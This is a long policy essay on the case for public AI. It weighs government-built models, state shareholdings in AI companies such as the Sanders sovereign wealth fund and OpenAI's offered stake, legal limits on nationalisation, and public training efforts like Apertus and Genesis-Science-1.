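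Schneier sees political oversight as one of the main benefits of a public model. He wants elected officials and the public to have a say in how the agency designs and trains it. Nighohossian worries about this oversight because officials who can correct a model's faults can also change it to serve their own interests. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected people's data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI. Those safeguards might work, but the politicians they are meant to restrain could weaken them.

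Supporters' better answer is that people could use a different model. Companies also choose their models' values, usually in private, and a public model would give people one more option. This answer works well for a student who wants help with an essay, but badly for Klein's guide to government services, because someone who distrusts the government's model still has to deal with the government. Political bias would do the most harm in services like that one, where the public model has no real competitor.

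### What existing research partnerships can offer

Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, makes a different criticism of the Vanderbilt plan in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He complains that Sitaraman and Pascal write as if the government had only ever worked with companies through defence contracts that run late and over budget. But the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have paid for national supercomputers for decades. Outside organisations run many of the laboratories, companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines, and scientists use them for public research.

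The criticism is largely fair. Sitaraman and Pascal discuss AI programmes at both agencies, but mostly to object that the programmes rely on private companies. They don't examine how well the older partnerships have worked. Schneier is more willing to build on existing programmes. He told Inside AI Policy that the National AI Research Resource, the pilot programme that relies on companies' donations, could "serve as a foundation" for a public option.

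The record of these partnerships supports a public option less than Lockwood's praise suggests. Government supercomputers serve a limited number of scientists, whereas a public option might have millions of users. Lockwood himself thinks these supercomputers are far less reliable than commercial AI systems, and he would love to see one of the best fully train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

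Lockwood considers staffing the biggest problem. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood, who says he believes in public service more than most people in the industry, calls this absurd because leading AI researchers would have to earn more than the president and many would hate working in a slow bureaucracy. Budget disputes are another danger. When Congress failed to pass a budget while he was doing government work, Lockwood got paid only because he worked for a contractor. In the same situation, a data centre full of chips could stand idle for weeks.

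Contractor-run laboratories are a familiar solution to some of these problems, and they may also be able to keep operating for a while without a budget. Universities could also do the work. New York State pays for Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, and leaves many technical decisions to scientists at partner universities. Sitaraman and Parek consider university networks relatively easy to set up because the institutions already exist, but they warn that a network would need enormous scale and years of reliable funding to compete with companies for talent.

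Officials need to know enough to judge what AI companies tell them, and Vincent and colleagues argue that building models teaches this better than regulating an industry does. A modest public model might be enough for that purpose. Lockwood doubts that any public body should try to match the leading companies. He thinks a government that wants to make AI safer has to work with them anyway, since they own the models that might be dangerous. That is true when the government wants to test a particular company's model.

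### Whether a subsidised model would drive out newcomers

Critics also complain that taxpayers' money would let the public model undercut private developers, especially new ones. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that the model would complement private investment without crowding it out. Lockwood agrees that there is "zero threat" of crowding out, but only because he expects the government to compete badly. His argument therefore offers little reassurance to supporters who expect the public model to be good.

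Critics' fears are also hard to reconcile, because a government model that is obsolete on arrival, as Nighohossian predicts, seems unlikely to destroy private competition. Both fears could come true, however, if a free but mediocre government model ruined start-ups that sell mediocre models cheaply, while OpenAI and Google, whose best models are far better, lost few customers. The public option would then protect the companies it was supposed to challenge. It would also compete with start-ups for scarce chips and engineers.

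Start-ups that build products on top of models would gain a cheap alternative to the big companies, and they probably far outnumber start-ups that train large models. Schneier and Sanders also doubt that start-ups training large models offer much independent competition, since most rely on the big companies' data centres and many eventually sell themselves to those companies. A public model priced to cover its costs would harm new developers less than a free one, but it would also do less for people who can't pay.

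### Why open weights may not be enough

Anyone can download a capable open-weight model for free, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that this doesn't remove the need for a public option, because weights alone are "inert". Unlike ordinary free software, which runs on an ordinary computer, a large model needs expensive chips to answer each question, engineers to keep it running, and often more training before it is useful for a particular job. They compare this to a free library so vast that readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide.

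They want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them. Universities, national laboratories, public utilities or nonprofits could host the models and let people use them over the internet. A public host could also collect user feedback in one place. Private companies use such feedback to improve their models, but feedback on open-weight models is scattered among many hosts. The drawback is that a public body would then have a record of what people ask, so Sitaraman and Pascal's privacy rules would matter a great deal.

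Commercial hosts already run many open-weight models at affordable prices. Tan and colleagues object that these hosts can change their terms or disappear. The objection is fairly weak because another host can usually run the same weights.

They have a stronger case when they worry about where new models will come from. In late May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's smaller Llama models about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000 monthly downloads, and OLMo 2, also from a nonprofit, had 29,000. The most popular open models thus come from rich companies, and Meta can stop publishing its models or attach stricter conditions to them at any time.

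Hosting an open-weight model is probably the cheapest form of public option, because the government doesn't pay for the original training run. The public could also have the best published model from the first day. But a public host can't make Meta or anyone else publish the next one. If the companies stopped publishing, it would be left with an ageing model until the government paid someone to train a replacement.

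## Would it be better to own the existing companies?

A government could avoid years of catching up by taking a stake in the companies that already make the best models. In 2026 a left-wing senator, a Republican president and OpenAI all supported some version of this, though they differed widely on how much the government should own and how it should use its ownership.

### The plans of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the most ambitious plan. The bill he introduced on 18 June would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. A new sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would then own half of each company. The fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, it would pay out $350 billion a year,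 or a little over $1,000 for each American.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no party could hold more than four seats. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including companies that reach that size later. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

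Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains that the government would also receive half of any shares a company issued afterwards. A company that issued $10 billion of new shares to pay for chips would therefore collect only $5 billion. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

OpenAI's offer is much smaller. In early July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. At the $852 billion valuation investors accepted in March, the shares would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes a plan to donate the shares to a public wealth fund and have other AI companies do the same. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would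 agree. A person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary" in Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and no deal seems to have followed.

President Trump likes the idea but hasn't settled on a plan. In June he said he was looking for ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, and that he "should be a stockbroker". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) connects that remark to his pride in the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

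By December Trump's attention had moved to Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers need. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that senior officials want people to take Trump's remarks about a stake in the company seriously. Such a purchase would not be unusual for this administration, which had acquired stakes in 41 companies by 1 December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

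Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government wait for the companies to fail before taking them over. (This Sanders is the data scientist who co-wrote the public option proposals, not the senator, whose bill he disagrees with.) In their August essay on Schneier on Security, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit, because a new model loses its value within months and competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would take over each one and divide it in two. One part would develop models under congressional supervision, like a national laboratory, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Executives and investors would get no rescue money, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

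Taking over failed AI companies would be cheaper than buying successful ones, and the government has rescued failing companies before, including General Motors in 2009. But a bankrupt AI lab is worth much less to its new owner than a bankrupt carmaker. General Motors owned factories, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and by Schneier and Nathan Sanders's own account the models would soon be out of date. The government would mainly acquire staff, while planning to cut their pay. Schneier and Sanders say anyone dissatisfied can leave, but if Google were still hiring, staff could move there and the government could be left with very little. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed by early December 2026.

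### What shares give their owner

A shareholder makes money when a company pays dividends or when the shares rise and the shareholder sells some. Intel's shares rose nearly 400% between August 2025, when the government took 9.9% of the company, and July 2026, but that gain provides no cash until the government sells shares. If the AI companies kept spending their revenue on chips and paid no dividends, the senator's fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to make its payments. After 14 years it would have sold about half of its shares and lost the votes that came with them.

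His office also promises that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government won't, which is only partly true. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose an investment, but the fund and everyone's payments would shrink. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill's supporters cite as a model and which paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, is protected by its investments in many industries. A fund that held only AI shares would not have that protection.

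Shares may also carry votes, though how much control they give depends on the company's rules. A nonprofit foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI, for example, but has legal control of it, so a government with 5%, or even 30%, might have very little say. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, quote Senator Bernie Sanders as wanting the public to have equal representation on each company's board, which would let its directors block decisions they thought harmful.

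Blocking a decision is easier than directing research. A board can dismiss the chief executive, refuse to pay for a data centre or delay a release. It doesn't normally choose the training data or decide whether to spend another week on a strange test result. Directors who meet a few times a year would struggle to judge such questions. A government that wanted control over the research would need its own staff inside the lab, such as the resident inspectors that Cheng and Katzke describe.

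*The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes the golden share that the US government obtained in U.S. Steel when it let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share reportedly lets the government block the company from moving abroad, reducing planned investment or relocating jobs. A similar share in an AI company could let the government block sales of model weights, or training runs above a certain size.

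The government got what it wanted in June 2026 without owning any shares. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, days after the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. A stake would bring the government income, and the votes would help if it wanted to change a company's general priorities, such as how many jobs the company tries to automate.

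Whoever wins the next election also gains control of the government's shareholder votes, so supporters of either party should consider how the other would use them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that Trump's stakes opened a "Pandora's box" for Democrats who want control of corporate boards. Mueller (2026) reported in October, in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

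### A shareholder that writes the rules

If the federal government owned part of an AI company, it would have a financial reason to delay competitors' products, and unlike ordinary investors, it can delay them. Suppose it owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a start-up asked for approval to release a model that did the same work at half the price. If the release would reduce the older company's value by a fifth, the government's stake would lose $10 billion, so it would do better as a shareholder if the approval took another six months. That would conflict with its duty as a regulator to consider only whether the model is safe, and with its interest in a lower price as a major buyer of AI.

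This could go wrong without anyone taking a bribe. An official may sincerely find the start-up's safety tests unconvincing, and it would be very hard to prove that he would have accepted the same tests from the government-owned company. The older company could also argue that shielding it from competition protects the public's savings. Harrell asks whether the government will favour firms it partly owns over competitors with better technology. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect it to, and think it would also relax rules that protect workers and users.

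Presidents care about looking successful, and Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts about Intel's share price. A president who has told voters that a stake is making them rich has a personal reason not to let its price fall. Most other officials don't have that reason, and a $10 billion stake may be too small to influence them, since the government spends trillions and they don't get any of the money.

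Intel's records suggest that companies expect something in return for giving the government shares. According to board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against "thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice to the board to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. This shows that the directors were thinking about political favour when they gave up the shares, but it doesn't prove that the government delivered the help or that any competitor suffered.

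OpenAI's offer looks similar. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it seemed more like a "political move" to win the administration's favour than a way to benefit the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a government stake well before the government delayed GPT-5.6, so the report of the offer about a week after the delay is weaker evidence of a political motive than it seems. But Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to such plans because they expect to gain more from friendly policies than they give away.

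The government already has a financial interest in how it enforces its chip export rules. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China for security reasons, but lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in exchange for part of the revenue, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains. The Treasury therefore makes money when an official approves a sale, and a stake in Nvidia would strengthen the incentive to approve. It would also give the government a reason to disfavor companies that design competing chips, though little reason to prefer one AI lab to another, since Nvidia sells to nearly all of them.

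The senator's bill has an advantage here over a deal with one company. His fund would own half of every large AI company, including successful newcomers, so it would matter little to the fund which of them won. The fund would still lose from a price war, because cheap AI makes the whole industry less valuable. The commissioners would have to promote fair competition and keep the fund solvent, and these duties would conflict in a price war. The tax could also discourage newcomers directly, because investors would know that half of a start-up would go to the government as soon as it had $200 million in annual sales. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the American Action Forum, which is on the free-market right, expects government directors to create "a perverse set of incentives".

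### Would a non-voting fund avoid the conflict?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that these problems come from badly designed stakes. The government could hold non-voting shares in a fund that the law separates from the rest of the government. Independent managers would run the fund under fixed rules and pay its income directly to citizens. The managers could not discuss the companies with regulators, and officials who approve or buy models would have no say over the fund. OpenAI's proposal could become something like this, although it leaves voting rights unsettled.

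This would solve much of the problem, because politicians could not use the shares to appoint friends to boards or dictate what a model says, and they could not spend the income on favourite projects. The money from the government's stakes currently has no set purpose, according to a July article in Fortune (2026).

Regulators would still know what the public owned. If every household received a payment that depended on the value of four AI companies, any rule that hurt those companies would be unpopular, and no legal barrier between offices can change that. The fund could reduce the bias against newcomers by taking the same percentage stake in each new developer, or by gradually exchanging its AI shares for a broad mix of investments. A broad fund would give voters less reason to protect AI companies, but also less of the gain if AI became enormously profitable.

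Nathan Sanders and Schneier think a tax would be simpler, and mention one on the energy that data centres use. They cite Norway as a warning against ownership. Its sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies, and they think this has not made the companies greener and that the government's dependence on them has held back action on climate change. The example doesn't support their argument very well, because the fund invests only abroad, and the state depends on Norwegian oil mainly through taxes and its direct ownership of oil fields and the company Equinor. A government that relies on taxes from an industry may also protect it.

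A general tax is still better than a stake in one respect, because it gives the government little reason to care which company earns the money. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, a larger claim on an AI company's earnings than a 5% stake would give it, but it takes the same percentage from a start-up as from OpenAI.

### Shleifer's test for state ownership

A government can get income from a tax or a passive fund, so the case for taking companies over has to rest on control. *State versus Private Ownership* (1998), by the economist Andrei Shleifer, examines when such control is worthwhile. He observes that if a government could write down exactly what it wanted, it could hire a private company to provide it, and ownership would hardly matter. But contracts leave things out. Private owners keep what they save, so they have strong reasons to invent better methods,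 but also to cut corners on anything the contract doesn't cover. State managers gain little from doing either.

Shleifer therefore expects state ownership to be better when four conditions hold: companies could save a lot of money by lowering quality in ways a contract can't prevent; innovation is relatively unimportant; competition is weak and customers can't choose effectively; and companies have little reason to worry about their reputation.

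Frontier AI fits the condition about quality quite well. A contract can require a company to run a list of safety tests, but it can't easily specify how hard researchers should look for problems nobody has thought of. A company in a hurry could pass every test on the list but spend only a week on an investigation that needed two months.

The condition that innovation be relatively unimportant clearly fails. Models improve so quickly that a lab with little reason to innovate would be far behind within a year or two. Some people would see slower innovation as an advantage, because they think AI is already advancing too fast to be safe. Shleifer's test assumes that innovation is good, so it can't settle whether they are right.

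Competition and concern for reputation work much better against routine failures than against rare catastrophes. A business whose AI model keeps making mistakes in its accounts can switch to another company and complain publicly. But if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have been customers of the model's developer, and ruining the developer's reputation afterwards would not help them.

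Shleifer's test therefore counts against state ownership of ordinary AI products and gives mixed results for catastrophic risks. Even for those risks, rules may be enough. Shleifer thinks that governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation, and that the case for private ownership is stronger when politicians use state companies to reward supporters. Nonprofit ownership is another option, since a nonprofit has less financial reason to cut corners. But Schneier and Nathan Sanders are critical of how this has worked in AI, saying that market incentives captured both OpenAI and Anthropic despite their founders' promises.

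The test also poses a problem for the plan to nationalise failed labs. If models have become nearly interchangeable, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders say, a state lab would lose less by innovating slowly. But when many suppliers offer interchangeable models, competition is strong, which is a reason to leave the work to private companies.

### The limits in American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Buying all of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost $852 billion. The government could build 22 one-gigawatt data centres for the same money, using Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion each. A failed company would be much cheaper, so the law is less of an obstacle to Schneier and Nathan Sanders's proposal than to nationalising a successful one.

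The senator's bill offers no compensation because it calls the transfer a tax. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, published by Reason (2026), argues that shares are private property and that seizing half of them is plainly confiscation. In an essay for the LPE Project, the scholars who proposed the underlying idea defend it as a creative use of tax law that would give the public revenue and a voice in the companies. Courts don't normally treat a tax as a taking. But most taxes are paid in money and leave the owner in charge, whereas this one would give the government half the votes. That makes the bill more vulnerable in court than a cash tax of the same size, and its supporters can't be confident of winning.

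A president who wanted to seize a lab without Congress's approval would face the precedent of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence, so he ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No specific law allowed the seizure. The companies sued, and on 2 June the court ruled against him.

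According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Congress had earlier refused to give presidents this power, and Justice Hugo Black's opinion rejected Truman's claim to have it as commander-in-chief. The court also decided the case quickly instead of leaving the owners to seek damages later. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, the court doubted whether the owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure and thought the harm to a working business might be impossible to measure. An AI lab could make the same argument more strongly, since it might lose its best researchers and its place at the frontier after a few months of disruption.

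The ruling limits presidents acting alone. Congress could still pass a law to take over an AI company and pay its owners. Existing laws also give presidents some power over private production, which is why officials could threaten to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

The government can get around the ruling more easily if the company consents. Truman seized the mills against their owners' wishes, while Intel and U.S. Steel formally agreed to give the government shares. Harrell points out that hardly any laws expressly permit such deals, but many are broad enough not to forbid them. He also says a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue. He thought a shareholder might, and an Intel shareholder's lawsuit made the board papers public. They show how little choice a company may feel it has. Intel depended on federal grants, and an AI company that needs the government's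 approval to release its models could be just as easy to pressure.

A full takeover would be harder to arrange by agreement. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific permission from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as a government agency. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want OpenAI and Anthropic to become corporations of this kind. Axios expects that even a small stake in the AI labs would need an act of Congress, because the grant programme behind the Intel deal was for chipmakers. Harrell suggests that Congress could stop further deals by forbidding agencies to buy shares, or to demand them in return for funding, unless a law specifically allows it.

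## Can a government train a frontier model?

A government that can't or won't take over an AI company could try to build a rival model. Several states have paid for large language models, and people use some of them for real work, but none was at the frontier in December 2026. Switzerland is the best case to start with because public institutions there trained a model themselves and published almost everything about it.

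### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. Training used up to 4,096 chips and 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

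Companies that publish open weights usually keep their training data secret. The Swiss team released its data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so another laboratory could in principle repeat the whole run. The team also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, and removed even copies collected years earlier. To keep the model from memorizing passages, the team left 2% of the tokens out of the training calculation. Supporters of a public option want this kind of openness and restraint, though excluding data may have made the model less capable.

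The team released an improved version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. They trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and taught both sizes to understand images and audio (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The small version followed instructions better than any model they compared it with. But the paper acknowledges that fully open models still trail open-weight ones overall, and the gap can be large. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Apertus 1.5 scored 56.4 and Gemma 4 scored 84.8. Google gives Gemma 4 away but keeps its best models proprietary.

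Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its users seem to care more about control than top performance. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

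The training went smoothly, despite Glenn Lockwood's doubts about the reliability of government supercomputers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had only one serious error in the larger model's run, which they blamed on faulty hardware. They went back to an earlier copy of the model and carried on.

The developers' problems came from a lack of time to experiment. They suspect the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was too low, but their schedule was too tight to test more values. They also tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but the model suddenly got worse and they had to undo the change. A leading company would probably have found both problems in smaller trial runs, which take up most of its research computing.

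### How much compute Apertus needed

Researchers often estimate training compute with the rule C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

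For the larger Apertus model, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra training for version 1.5 raises the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that. At that rate, the original run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost around $13 million, which a medium-sized city could pay.

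The leading companies don't publish such figures for their best models. Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. By these estimates, GPT-4 needed about three times as much compute as Apertus, and Grok 4 about 80 times as much.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap has since grown. Suppose OpenAI ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, its estimated total at the end of 2025, for a year. If it used half of them for research and spent a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, as it did in 2024, those runs would total about 10²⁷ operations, 170 times the Apertus figure. OpenAI may have divided this compute among several models, but it has also kept adding chips.

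Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the rule should count only those parameters. The estimate for Apertus covers only the main stage of training. Leading companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning afterwards, so their real advantage is probably larger.

### Genesis-Science-1

The US government has much more money than Switzerland, but its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, leaves the training to a company. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, announced the programme's first open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1. It is meant to help scientists with tasks such as repairing old code and working out why a simulation stopped halfway.

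Arcee AI does most of the work of building Genesis-Science-1. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company finds the compute, prepares the training data, trains the model and releases it. Scientists at the national laboratories provide experimental data, simulation results and software, choose the research tasks, and judge whether the model's answers are sound. Outside organisations can also offer material through a website run by Argonne National Laboratory.

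This division of labour is sensible, since nobody else has the national laboratories' data. But the Department of Energy owns Frontier and Aurora, two of the world's fastest supercomputers, and still left Arcee to find the chips. Genesis-Science-1 is supposed to have about a trillion parameters, so training it on a government machine would have been the test Lockwood wanted.

It is unclear how the department chose Arcee. On 7 August, about two weeks after the announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) invited other organisations to offer open-weight models for the programme. On the project's website, the Department of Energy (2026) lists Arcee as its only partner. Neither the invitation nor the website mentions a competition for the first model. Arcee was an obvious candidate because few American companies train large open-weight models from scratch, but a competitor that wanted the job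 has no way of knowing why it wasn't chosen.

The arrangement may have helped Arcee with investors. Eight weeks after the announcement, the company raised money at a valuation of more than $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). But investors had another good reason to be interested, because Arcee had built its entire 2025 range of models for about $20 million, including salaries.

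Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations "later this year". By early December the company did not seem to have released any of them, and there were no test results to judge the model by.

Even if the release goes well, Genesis-Science-1 probably won't be a frontier model. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that he wants to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, including GLM Flash from the Beijing company Z.ai. Arcee has promised a trillion parameters, but the model will probably use only a small fraction of them for each token, since Arcee's largest earlier model uses 13 billion of its 400 billion. If Genesis-Science-1 used the same proportion and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the larger Apertus model. Both assumptions are guesses, but Arcee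 would have to exceed them many times over to approach the leading companies in computation.

### Who pays for the Genesis Mission

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Much of the money announced so far goes to research teams that want to use AI. The Department of Energy announced over $320 million in December 2025, then held a $293 million competition for research teams. In October 2026 it added $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By then the programme had 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Even a few billion dollars pays for little of a frontier model when the government divides it among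 hundreds of projects.

Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, but in the form of computing, tokens and access to their models. Most of this comes from 11 companies that had pledged $2.4 billion by October. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, along with contributions from Anthropic and Google.

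The two sums together don't amount to a $7.5 billion budget, because the government can't use OpenAI's credits to hire an engineer or buy chips from someone else, and $200 million of credits presumably costs OpenAI less than $200 million to provide. The companies also expect something back. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks as saying that companies invest first and "then the revenue will flow". Scientists who use a company's model for a year on donated credits may well want to keep using it when the credits run out.

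The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend in 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he has also had to deny that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis.

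### Hiring and buying at a company's speed

The regular US civil service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but a government would have trouble matching even less extreme ones. Even if a contractor set the salaries, Congress would provide the money, and its members might object to paying a researcher ten times what they earn.

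Switzerland relied on academics to train Apertus, many of whom probably cared more about publishing interesting research than about getting rich, but they may not stay long. The 2025 report on Apertus lists 17 people in its core team. The 2026 report lists only six of them in the core team and two as contributors, and doesn't mention the other nine. Some may have finished their degrees or moved to other parts of the project. This turnover is normal at a university, but each departure can take away knowledge about training that nobody wrote down.

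Governments are also at a disadvantage when they need to take a large risk quickly, because an official who bet most of an agency's budget on one project would probably have to explain the decision to a congressional committee. Arcee had only $30 million when it began training models from scratch, and it spent about two-thirds of its capital on the effort. McQuade told Fortune that he had "bet the company" on the decision.

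The Department of Energy can't be sure how much money it will have. The 2027 budget year began in October 2026, but in late November Congress still hadn't agreed on a budget. A temporary law, due to expire on 11 December, kept the department's funding at the previous year's level. A laboratory that has to order chips months ahead can't plan well without knowing its budget.

But governments aren't always slow. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first Genesis awards only weeks after President Trump signed the order creating the programme. The department can also get hardware by partnering with companies. Its timeline (Department of Energy, 2026) includes Lux, a supercomputer built with AMD, and two others, Equinox and Solstice, built with Oracle and Nvidia.

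Nvidia announced in 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. If the department used all of them to train one model for 100 days, it could perform nearly 10²⁷ operations, about the same as the rough estimate for OpenAI's final runs in a year. The government could therefore have enough compute for a serious attempt. But scientists who wanted to use Solstice would have to wait more than three months, and the department would need other chips for the experiments before the final run.

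### Why China relies on companies

Even in China, where leaders face fewer legal limits and can direct money and people more easily, the best-known models come from companies rather than the government: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax's models and Z.ai's GLM. These companies get most of their money from private investors or other businesses. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

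State institutions do train models. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the team behind ScienceOne Omni, a model for scientific research whose second version came out in July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026). It has much the same purpose as Genesis-Science-1. Science is attractive for a state model because the government already employs many scientists and owns data that companies lack.

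A state-backed institute was once much closer to the frontier. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work, had also helped found the company now called Z.ai. Companies took the lead over the next few years, with some of the same people. Public money had still helped train these researchers and let them attempt a project of that size.

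The Chinese government now helps companies in less direct ways. City-owned investment funds, including Hangzhou's, have bought shares in Z.ai. Some local governments give developers vouchers that cover part of their computing costs, and a national fund invests in the domestic chip industry.

Chinese officials can also give companies orders. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the assessment covers whether the answers are politically acceptable. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, to encourage them to use Chinese ones. Developers that want better chips may see this as a hindrance.

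This arrangement gives Chinese leaders a lot of control without requiring them to run a laboratory. They also don't have to guess which company will succeed, because several compete and investors bear many of the losses. South Korea also supports private developers, which it chooses through a contest. China's decision to rely on companies is fairly strong evidence that state training is hard to do well, since legal limits can't explain it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese leaders may not believe that AGI is close enough to justify a state takeover, and they could change their minds.

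### What money could fix

A government that wanted to match the $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would need $2 billion to $5 billion a year for all its research computing, if final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of that budget. MiniMax and Z.ai spent between a third and two-fifths as much on staff as on research compute. Adding staff at that ratio brings the total to roughly $3 billion to $7 billion a year, not counting the cost of running the model for the public. The total would be higher for a government that paid American salaries or wanted to match the larger training runs of 2026.

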